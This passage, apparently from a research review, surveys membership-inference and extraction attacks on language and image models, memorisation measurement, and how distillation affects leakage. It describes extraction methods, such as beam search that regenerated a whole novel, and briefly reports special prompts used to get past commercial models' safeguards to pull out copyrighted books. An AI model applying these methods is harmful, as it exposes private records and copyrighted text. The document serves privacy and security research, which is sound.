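A single appearance in the training data left a clear trace on average. In the 4,832 pairs where both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85% of the time. The average effect was 0.022 natural-log units per token, or about 0.03 bits. That is more than twenty times what each token would get if the model spread 3.6 bits per parameter evenly over its 4 trillion training tokens. Over a document of 4,000 tokens, the effect adds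 up to nearly 130 bits.

Loss alone barely distinguished documents in the training data from others, with an AUC of 0.519, roughly as the scaling law predicts. The best attack without a reference model reached 0.566. Comparing each document's probability under the target model and a reference model raised the AUC to 0.767. Training had therefore left a detectable trace, and most of the difficulty in finding it came from not knowing how probable each document would have been if the model had not trained on it.

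Even so, the comparison could rarely show whether a particular document had been in the data. With one threshold for all documents and a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 3.8% of the documents that had been in the data. Allowing for the statistical noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. The effect varied so much between documents that its standard deviation, 0.031 in the same units, was larger than its average.

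The result depends heavily on the kind of document. When the attacker set a separate threshold for each source, the simple comparison caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which tend to be short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. The average effect per token was similar in the two groups, but the StackExchange scores varied less, so the shift stood out more.

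More copies made detection much easier. Among arXiv papers, the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These rates are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy.

Documents inserted early and late in training left traces of about the same size in the final model. Copies of the model saved during training showed that early documents had made a much larger impression, because the learning rate was higher, but at most about 21% of it survived. Late documents made a smaller impression, of which about 82% survived. Under this schedule, the larger initial impression and the greater forgetting nearly cancelled, which may help explain why the experiments described earlier disagreed about whether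 early or late data are safer.

Further training did not remove the evidence either. Banaei and colleagues turned both pretrained models into assistants using the institute's full training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### Accusing one document or a whole collection

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can be wrong about most of the documents it flags if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. With a detection rate of 3.8%, the attack flags about 8 of those 200 and 998 of the other documents, so more than 99% of the flagged documents are false positives. If half of the candidates had been in the training data, 79% of the flagged documents would be correct identifications.

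*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that LiRA's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels when developers used standard measures against overfitting and the evaluation assumed a realistic share of records from the training data. LiRA's ranking of records from most to least suspicious remained informative, so the attack is more useful to an auditor looking for exposed records than to someone trying to prove that a particular record was used.

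Evidence about many documents adds up, as the small effects on 10,000 averages did. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a far better chance of detecting that a model was trained on its work than the writer of a single letter has.

That calculation assumes the exact comparison run. An independent run by the institute on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, requiring 14 pairs. With the published model from just before mid-training, which an outsider can download, the number rose to 87. The collection must also be compared with documents of the same kind that the model certainly did not train on. Such documents are hard to find, and many earlier studies went wrong because they lacked them.

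### Why many early successes were artefacts

To test an attack on a released model, a researcher needs records known to be in its training data (members) and records known not to be (non-members). A common shortcut was to take members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Hayes and colleagues note that studies that did this reported AUCs of around 0.8.

But texts from different years differ in their topics and vocabulary. An article that mentions a recent election must be recent, and a reader can tell that without using the model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes a test by Meeus and colleagues in which a simple classifier separated the supposed members from the non-members almost perfectly on widely used test sets. The classifier only counted the words in each text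 and did not use the language model at all. A high score on such a test set is therefore not evidence that the model leaked anything.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided the shortcut in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by taking members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion. The attacks often did little better than guessing. Critics replied that this design deliberately makes the two groups as similar as possible, and so departs from the usual form of the test. The objection has some force if the aim is to measure what a real attacker could achieve, since real attackers may use any clue they have. But a fair measurement of leakage has to exclude clues from a text's date, because they don't come from the model.

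The OLMo 2 experiment showed a less obvious version of the same mistake. Inserting many arXiv papers into the training data also raised the probability the model assigned to arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out. This increase was larger than the extra increase a paper got from being inserted itself. The model had become better at predicting arXiv papers in general. When the researchers compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection does not help, because the same bias affects every document in it.

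Large models do hold a trace of ordinary documents. Attacks detect it clearly when documents are randomly assigned to be in or out of the training data and the attack uses a closely matched reference model. But after researchers discovered that earlier test sets were flawed, near-chance results from attacks without a reference model came to look like evidence that there was no trace.

### Fine-tuned models give away much more

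The attacks work far better on fine-tuned models, which often have more than enough capacity to memorise their new data. The attacker often has a good reference model too, because the developer started from a model that anyone can download.

Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained an attack instead of designing one by hand. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows exactly which texts were used, and so can produce unlimited labelled examples. The researchers fine-tuned ten transformers on three collections of text. At each token, they recorded 154 numbers describing the predictions of the fine-tuned model and the original, and trained a small network to recognise from the sequence whether a text was in the fine-tuning data.

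On transformers and datasets it had not seen before, the learned attack had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.622 for a loss threshold. The difference was larger where it matters most:

| Attack on fine-tuned transformers | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Loss compared with the original model | 5.6% | 1.4% |
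| Learned attack | 37.5% | 17.1% |

The same attack, without further training, also worked on three language models with quite different internal designs, with an AUC between 0.936 and 0.972. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the trace comes from the training objective these models share, not from anything specific to transformers. But the attack requires each model's scores for every possible next token, which many commercial services withhold.

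Smaller models leak less under the same fine-tuning. In *Win-k*, Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy (2025) fine-tuned eight models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters for two passes over short texts, then tested each on 350 texts from its training data and 350 texts outside it. They also adapted an existing attack, min-k, to small models. Min-k looks at the tokens that a model found least probable, on the theory that a text it has trained on should contain few very improbable tokens. Small models assign erratic probabilities to single tokens, so win-k averages over a few neighbouring tokens before picking out the least probable stretches.

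On Wikipedia text, the AUC of win-k rose with the size of the Pythia model, from 0.751 at 70 million parameters to 0.789 at 160 million, 0.960 at 410 million and 0.984 at 1 billion. Arkhmammadova and colleagues attribute the smaller models' lower scores to their limited capacity to memorise. But even the smallest Pythia's score was higher than any AUC that LiRA reached on models pretrained with a single pass over 20 tokens per parameter, including the one with a billion parameters. The type of model mattered too. A MobileLLM model with 350 million parameters scored 0.641, less than the smallest Pythia.

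A tiny model fine-tuned on a company's customer messages may therefore expose those messages more than a far larger model trained on the whole web exposes a typical page, although the number of parameters alone would suggest the opposite.

### The average record and the most exposed ones

The evidence supports a limited version of the argument from size. When ordinary text appears once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, an outsider can seldom tell whether a particular page was in the data. The page leaves only a faint trace, which varies with the order of training, and detecting it takes a reference model that few outsiders could build.

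This does not hold for the records most at risk. Chen and colleagues, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues, re-examined these attacks statistically and found that overall performance is often low but that a considerable number of outliers are easy to tell apart. In the OLMo 2 experiment, which used one model with a fixed capacity, the chance of detection at the same false-positive rate ranged from a few per cent for an arXiv paper to more than half for a StackExchange post. An arXiv paper was easier to detect when the training data contained eight copies of it than when it contained one, whichever attack was used on the single copy.

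A record that a membership test misses may still be extractable. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that LiRA identified most reliably in their 140-million-parameter model, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and measured the probability it assigned to the next 50. They found no correlation between how reliably LiRA identified a document and how easily it could be extracted. LiRA depends on how much training on a record changed the model's loss, whereas extraction requires the complete text to be probable enough for the model to produce it. A common passage can easily be that probable even if training on one more copy changes the loss very little.

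## Recovering training text and images from models smaller than their data

In an extraction attack, the attacker may have only the first line of a page and tries to get the model to output the rest. Success shows that a model too small to store all its training data can still leak some of it, provided that the output is memorised and not just a good guess.

### How researchers measure extraction

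The usual test splits 100 tokens of training text into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and compares its continuation with the suffix. In the greedy version, the model picks its most probable token at every step, so its output is always the same, and the passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match. A model that predicts language well can easily get a shorter passage right by chance. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, 50 tokens is the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence of extraction.

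An example is a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, which begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion parameters, completes the sentence correctly but ends it with an ellipsis where the novel has a full stop. This counts as a failure under the greedy test.

The probabilistic version instead calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. With *s*₁ to *s*₅₀ for the tokens of the suffix, that is

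$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr(s_t\mid\text{prefix},\,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

The tester runs all 100 tokens through the model once and reads off the fifty probabilities, without generating any text. For the sentence about Tom and Daisy, *p* is 14.3%, so the model produces the exact text about once in seven attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This test is stricter than it seems, because *p* is the product of fifty token probabilities. To reach 0.1%, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. At 50% each, which would already be very good prediction, *p* would be about one in a quadrillion.

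At the earlier estimate of nearly 3 bits per token for ordinary text, a 50-token suffix takes about 150 bits to encode. If the model gives that suffix a probability of 0.1%, encoding it takes only about 10 bits. Unless the passage is unusually predictable, the model must have memorised most of the 140-bit difference.

To check this, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended. For the new prose in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, produced no passage with a probability close to the threshold. Even with prefixes of 200 tokens or more, only one of about 62,000 suffixes reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and popular quotations, which also appear in many other places.

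### Larger models give up more text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first well-known extraction attack on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They identified about 600 memorised passages from its 40 gigabytes of training text. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it can store less than 0.7 gigabytes. The training text would still take up about 3.6 gigabytes if it compressed as well as Wikipedia does.

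The 600 passages were only those the researchers happened to find. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched more systematically by prompting models with prefixes from their training data. They mainly used the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. For each prompt length, they tested about 50,000 passages, chosen so that text repeated many times in the training data was well represented.

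Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points, and this log-linear trend fitted the four models almost perfectly (R² = 99.8%). The share also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies and of the prompt length. The researchers extracted 33% of the passages from the largest model with 50-token prompts and 65% with 450-token prompts.

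The same trend could have appeared because larger models are better at predicting text in general. As a control, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases.

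The slope of 19 points applies to a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of the passages, and the smallest model reproduced 4%. Making the model 48 times larger added only 3 points. GPT-2 reproduced the last 50 tokens of 2% of the passages.

From the random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2. This is consistent with the limits on the model's capacity. One per cent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes of text, which would compress to roughly 0.7 gigabytes, and its 6 billion parameters can store about 2.7 gigabytes.

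Extraction also increased with model size in the other model families, but the rates were very different. T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, memorised far less than GPT-Neo. For passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, extraction succeeded on 3.5% with the 3-billion-parameter T5 model and 53.6% with a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The tests differed, though, because T5 had to fill gaps in a passage and GPT-Neo had to continue one.

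Meta's OPT models make a closer comparison because, like GPT-Neo, they continue text. Their deduplicated training data overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, although it was more than 500 times larger. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the data was prepared more carefully or because its contents differed. Size is therefore a good guide to how much text can be extracted from models within a similarly trained family, but a poor one for comparing models from different developers.

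### Whole novels from one model

An average extraction rate can also hide large differences between works. The 2025 book study tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers chose half at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They tested random passages from the whole collection on Llama 3.1 70B, and only about 0.6% were extractable. They then tested each of the 200 books from beginning to end, starting a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each book they measured coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable suffix.

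Coverage was below 2% for most books and models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was nearly complete for George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. In *1984*, 54% of the text lay in suffixes that the model would produce at least once in four attempts. The table shows how coverage falls as the required probability rises, and compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

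| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

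At the two higher thresholds, Pythia 12B yields more of *Sandman Slim* than a model almost six times its size, but the amounts are tiny. In a novel of half a million characters, 0.26% is 1,300 characters, which might be little more than the copyright page. This shows that a larger model does not necessarily leak more of every work, but it is weak evidence that smaller models pose a comparable risk.

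Coverage of the same book can differ widely between models of similar size, so other factors matter a lot. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B, and both were trained on Books3, yet coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold was 25% for the older model and 91% for the newer one. Meta trained the newer model on far more text, so coverage should have fallen if tokens per parameter determined the risk. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49% with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Nobody outside DeepSeek and Alibaba knows whether their models were trained on the full book, so part of the difference may come from the data.

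Within a model family, smaller models generally memorised much less. With longer prefixes, most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but less than half could be extracted from the 8-billion-parameter version. For some books, lengthening the prefix greatly increased how much could be extracted. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in the 70B model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

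These tests supply a correct prefix for every passage, so they require someone to have the book already. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also tried to generate the whole text from its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, prompted only by its own recent output. It tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

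Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that Ahmed and colleagues used special prompts to get past the safeguards of deployed commercial models and extracted substantial parts of copyrighted books almost word for word.

### How much room a novel takes

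*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At the 8.9% to which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, the novel comes to about 24 kilobytes, or 193,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, so the novel's share is

$$\frac{193{,}000}{252\times10^{9}}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}300{,}000}$$

A novel twice as long as *The Great Gatsby* would take up about one part in 650,000 of the model's capacity. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from much smaller models, but even if the true capacity were a hundred times lower, *The Great Gatsby* would still take up less than a ten-thousandth of it.

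The model might even have room for all of Books3. If the average book is twice as long as *The Great Gatsby*, the collection would compress to about 10 gigabytes, roughly a third of the 31.5 gigabytes that the model can store. Training also uses that capacity for many other things, including the general patterns that make such compression possible. Still, a lack of room for books can't by itself explain the low average of 0.6%.

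*The Great Gatsby* would need only one part in 150,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, so lack of room for a particular novel also cannot explain why that model memorises less. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise a text in fewer training passes and forget less of it, which is a likelier explanation. Reducing a model's size might therefore make it less likely to memorise a book, even while it still had far more capacity than the book needs.

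### Near-verbatim extraction

Exact matching misses copies that differ from the original by a comma or a space. To count them, a tester has to add up the probabilities of all continuations close to the true suffix. There are far too many to check one by one, since changing up to two of 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants. Sampling from the model until the total is reliable can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

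*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. At each step, the search extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations by its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it keeps all 800 results and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true text, where an edit inserts, removes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound, because the search may discard some near copies. For the sentence about careless people, the probability is 14.3% for the exact text and at least 71.6% when near copies are included.

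They applied this method to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from its training data.

| Test | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 0.61% |
| Greedy, up to five edits | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, exact | 1.42% |
| Probabilistic, up to five edits | 2.57% |

The most lenient test finds about four times as many passages as the strictest. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference, because the rate for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero. The OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters had lower rates and a smaller gap between the greedy and probabilistic tests.

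The effect of size was much larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2. The number of extractable passages rose from 240 with 7 billion parameters to 535 with 13 billion and 4,324 with 70 billion, an 18-fold increase for a tenfold increase in size. Of the passages extracted from the largest model, 1,606 qualified only when near copies counted. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned from several editions of the novel.

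Exact-match tests can therefore understate how quickly extraction grows with model size. This matters more for prose than for secrets like the key-safe code, because a code with one wrong digit won't open the safe, though it still narrows the search.

### Images from a few bytes each

Image generators have even less room per training record. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, attacked a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million parameters. They put its training set at 160 million images, far fewer than the five billion in the dataset from the Getty case. At two bytes per parameter, the model has

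$$\frac{890\times10^{6}\times2}{160\times10^{6}}\approx11\ \text{bytes per training image}$$

An uncompressed picture at the model's resolution of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes. If training had divided the weights evenly among the pictures, none could have been recoverable.

The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training data. They ran the model 500 times on each caption, starting from different random noise each time, and generated 175 million pictures. Different noise should produce different pictures unless the model has memorised an image. If at least ten of the 500 pictures for a caption were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training data.

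They recovered 94 training images by a strict numerical measure of similarity, and 109 when they included near copies identified by eye. More than half showed a recognisable person. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but the search targeted such images and would have missed others.

Images in the Getty dataset average 44 kilobytes. At that size, 109 images would take up 4.8 megabytes, or about 0.3% of the model at two bytes per parameter. The model could therefore hold all 109, even though its size works out to only 11 bytes per training image.

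The experiment also supports the claim that a typical image is fairly safe. Even among the most duplicated images, the attack recovered only about one in 3,200. It recovered none of the 10,000 images that differed most from the rest of the training data.

Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable. The same method recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Imagen's greater capacity, but Imagen also trained for longer and on fewer images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

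They also recovered 1,280 images from 16 models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. This result is less relevant to the argument from size. Each model trained on 25,000 of the pictures, which take up only about 77 megabytes uncompressed, so the models' limited size may hardly have mattered.

Later work has found many more memorised images in Stable Diffusion. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), Kim and No assembled 458 prompts that make version 1.4 reproduce a training image, whatever random noise it starts from. They traced much of the copying to how the software handles short prompts.

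Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into a row of 77 vectors before generating a picture. The software fills any unused places by repeating the end-of-text marker, whose vector summarises the whole prompt. All previously reported prompts that trigger copying of training images have fewer than 40 tokens, so the image generator receives more than 30 near-copies of the summary. Kim and No used a different filler and blanked out the original end marker, which greatly reduced copying without lowering image quality.

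This change did not alter the model's weights, so anything they had memorised was still there. A drop in extraction can therefore mean that one way of retrieving a stored image no longer works, even though the image may remain in the weights. Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer repeats the end marker and reproduces far fewer exact copies, but its developers had also retrained it, so the new filler may not be the only reason.

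There is little evidence on memorisation in newer image generators. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or the FLUX family for it. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) had too few verified cases of copying from SDXL, another successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion, so it fine-tuned the model on 51 known pairs of prompts and images to create some. The shortage of reported copies from newer models may only reflect a lack of testing.

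Some language models also work by diffusion, starting with a passage of blanks and filling in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Luo and colleagues found that these models were more likely to reproduce training text word for word when they filled in fewer tokens per step. Given the same type of prompt to complete, the diffusion models revealed less personal data than ordinary language models did. The amount an attacker can extract therefore depends on how a model generates its output as well as on its size.

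### Memory or good prediction?

All these results depend on the assumption that a model has memorised any training text it outputs. Morris and colleagues dispute this, because a model may also produce the text by predicting well.

They trained models on web text without exact duplicates, gave them the first 32 tokens of each 64-token passage, and checked whether the greedy continuation matched the other 32. With very small training sets, they could extract every passage. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 passages that the models had never seen. They concluded that, with enough deduplicated data, all successful extraction comes from generalisation.

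Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, agree that producing training text does not prove memorisation. They propose also running every extraction test on matched text the model has not seen. For example, a model asked to repeat a given sentence does so equally well with training text and new text, so success is not evidence of memorisation. They also used a published method, which searches for a short prompt that elicits a chosen quotation, to make Llama 2 13B output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

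The tester scores the training passages and unseen passages of the same kind and length with the same procedure. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold so that no more than that share of the unseen passages score above it. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

This method was applied to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data ended and 5,000 from afterwards. Given a 50-token prefix, the model's greedy output matched a suffix of only 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be expected from good prediction alone.

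With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The false positives came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Longer suffixes produce fewer matches but much better evidence of memorisation. In the probabilistic version, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised, while the threshold for a 50-token suffix was below one in 100,000. The book study's threshold of 0.1% is over a hundred times stricter than this 50-token threshold.

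Cooper and colleagues also object that Morris and colleagues did not allow for near-duplicates. If the training data contained slightly different copies of the supposedly unseen passages, the models could have memorised those copies, which would make the rate for unseen text too high. The criticism is fair because removing exact duplicates does not remove near-duplicates. But it does not by itself show that the models had memorised passages that occurred only once.

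The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both compare training text with unseen text. Morris and colleagues show that extraction can provide no evidence of memorisation when a model has trained on a very large collection without repeats and the test uses short endings, but not that this holds for released models, whose training data contains many copies of popular texts. The matched comparisons show that at least one such model reproduces long passages of its training data far more often than prediction can explain, but do not establish how many of those passages occurred only once.

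The comparison also works for a single book. Cooper and colleagues paired books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed the later books' quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and used the probability of the later book's most probable passage as the threshold for the earlier one. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised almost none of *Killer Instinct* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but more than half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and over two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%).

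These figures are less certain than the Wikipedia rates because each threshold depends on one comparison book and has no known false-positive rate. But they remain high with stricter thresholds. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes.

Much of this memorised text is impossible to extract by repeated prompting. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with small errors allowed. The rest of the memorised text remains open to membership inference, a weaker form of leakage.

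## What happens to leakage when a trained model is made smaller

Many of the small models that run on phones and laptops started out as larger ones. Developers shrink a large model because the result often performs better than a small model trained from scratch. But a shrunk model starts with whatever the large one had memorised, so measurements on models that were always small do not show how much a shrunk model leaks.

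One limit applies to any method of shrinking that uses only the large model and not its training records. With *X* for the records,

$$I(X;M_{\text{small}})\le I(X;M_{\text{large}})$$

By the data processing inequality, shrinking a trained model cannot add information about its training records if the method uses only the model itself. Rounding the weights meets this condition, but training the shrunk model on the same records again does not, and leakage can then rise. Even where the inequality holds, it does not determine how much information shrinking removes or how easily an attacker can extract what remains.

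### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). For a language model, those outputs are the probabilities *p*_T(*v*) that the teacher gives to every possible next token *v*, and the student minimises

$$L=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

which is zero only when its own probabilities *p*_S(*v*) match. If the teacher trains on private records and the student only on public ones, the student never sees a private record. Several researchers have proposed this arrangement as a privacy defence.

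In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how well distillation prevents leakage. They removed 5,275 duplicates from the CIFAR-10 pictures and split the rest, using 30,000 for the teacher and 14,725 for the student. They did the same with shopping records, hospital records and Wikipedia text. Then they ran the LiRA attack with 100 reference models that had each gone through the whole distillation procedure. They attacked more than 1,000 models, which let them measure the attack's accuracy for each record.

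Distillation lowered the average risk but hardly lowered it for many records. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student.

In one example, training a teacher on a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird", changed the bird probabilities it gave to other pictures with similar red colouring. Of the ten pictures that revealed most about the parrot, only two showed birds. An attacker who saw only the predictions on those ten pictures could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data. A student that is trained to copy such predictions also picks up information about the parrot.

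Training the student made the trace of the private records easier to find. The attack on trained students did better than one that used only the teacher's outputs on the images used to train the students, although the students could not contain more information about the private records than those outputs did.

Jagielski and colleagues describe a single network design for each dataset, so their experiment shows what passes from teacher to student but not how the student's size affects it. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues varied the student's size in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on 5,500 instructions with answers, then distilled them into smaller ones using a separate 5,500 from the same collection. None of the six distillation methods they tried stopped membership inference on the teacher's training records.

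Smaller students leaked less. With a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as the teacher, the average AUC was 0.610 for a student with 774 million parameters, 0.587 for one with 355 million and 0.576 for one with 124 million. Over the same range, the students' performance fell from 86% of the teacher's to 78%. The strongest attack scored about 0.68 on the largest students and 0.98 on the teacher, so distillation provided most of the protection and using a smaller student added comparatively little.

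The paper also reports that students memorise 11.35% of the samples their teachers memorise. That figure is the share of samples for which both models reproduced the same number of tokens. The number of tokens could be small, so the figure is weak evidence about memorisation of whole passages.

### Distilled and ordinary models of the same size

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the most useful comparison for the argument from size in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned a large teacher on a million web passages of 256 tokens each, then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one by distillation and one in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorised if it passed the usual greedy test with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

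| Models (teacher, small model) | Text | Teacher | Small, ordinary training | Small, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12B, 1.4B) | Web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia (12B, 1.4B) | Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 2 (7B, 1B) | Web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 1.7B) | Web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The distilled models memorised between a quarter and a half as much as ordinary models of the same size, and they predicted new text slightly better. Capacity cannot explain the difference, because a model with 1.4 billion parameters can store 5 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, while a million web passages contain only about 0.8 billion bits at 3 bits per token.

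The training signal is a better explanation. In ordinary training, if the model gives a random digit a probability of 0.1, the push towards that digit is 0.9, because the target is 1. In distillation the target is the teacher's probability, so if the teacher gives the digit 0.3, the push is only 0.2. Developers often also flatten the teacher's probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, which Borkar and colleagues used, a token with a probability of 0.98 drops to about 0.41 if the remaining 0.02 is spread evenly over 100 other tokens.

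The Pythia students memorised mainly passages that are easy for any model of their family to memorise. Of the 706 passages they memorised, the teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorised 676. The students memorised only 18 of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. Students trained on text written by the teacher, instead of on its probabilities, memorised 50 of them. According to earlier work by Dankers and Raunak that the paper cites, students in machine translation typically inherit what the teacher has memorised when they are trained on its translations.

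All the small models had already been pretrained, so this is not a comparison with a model trained from scratch. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to one, the researchers took a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from late in its pretraining and trained it by distillation on the next stretch of training data, in five passes. The distilled model reproduced 0.06% of the passages, compared with 0.27% for the original model, which had processed the same stretch once in ordinary training.

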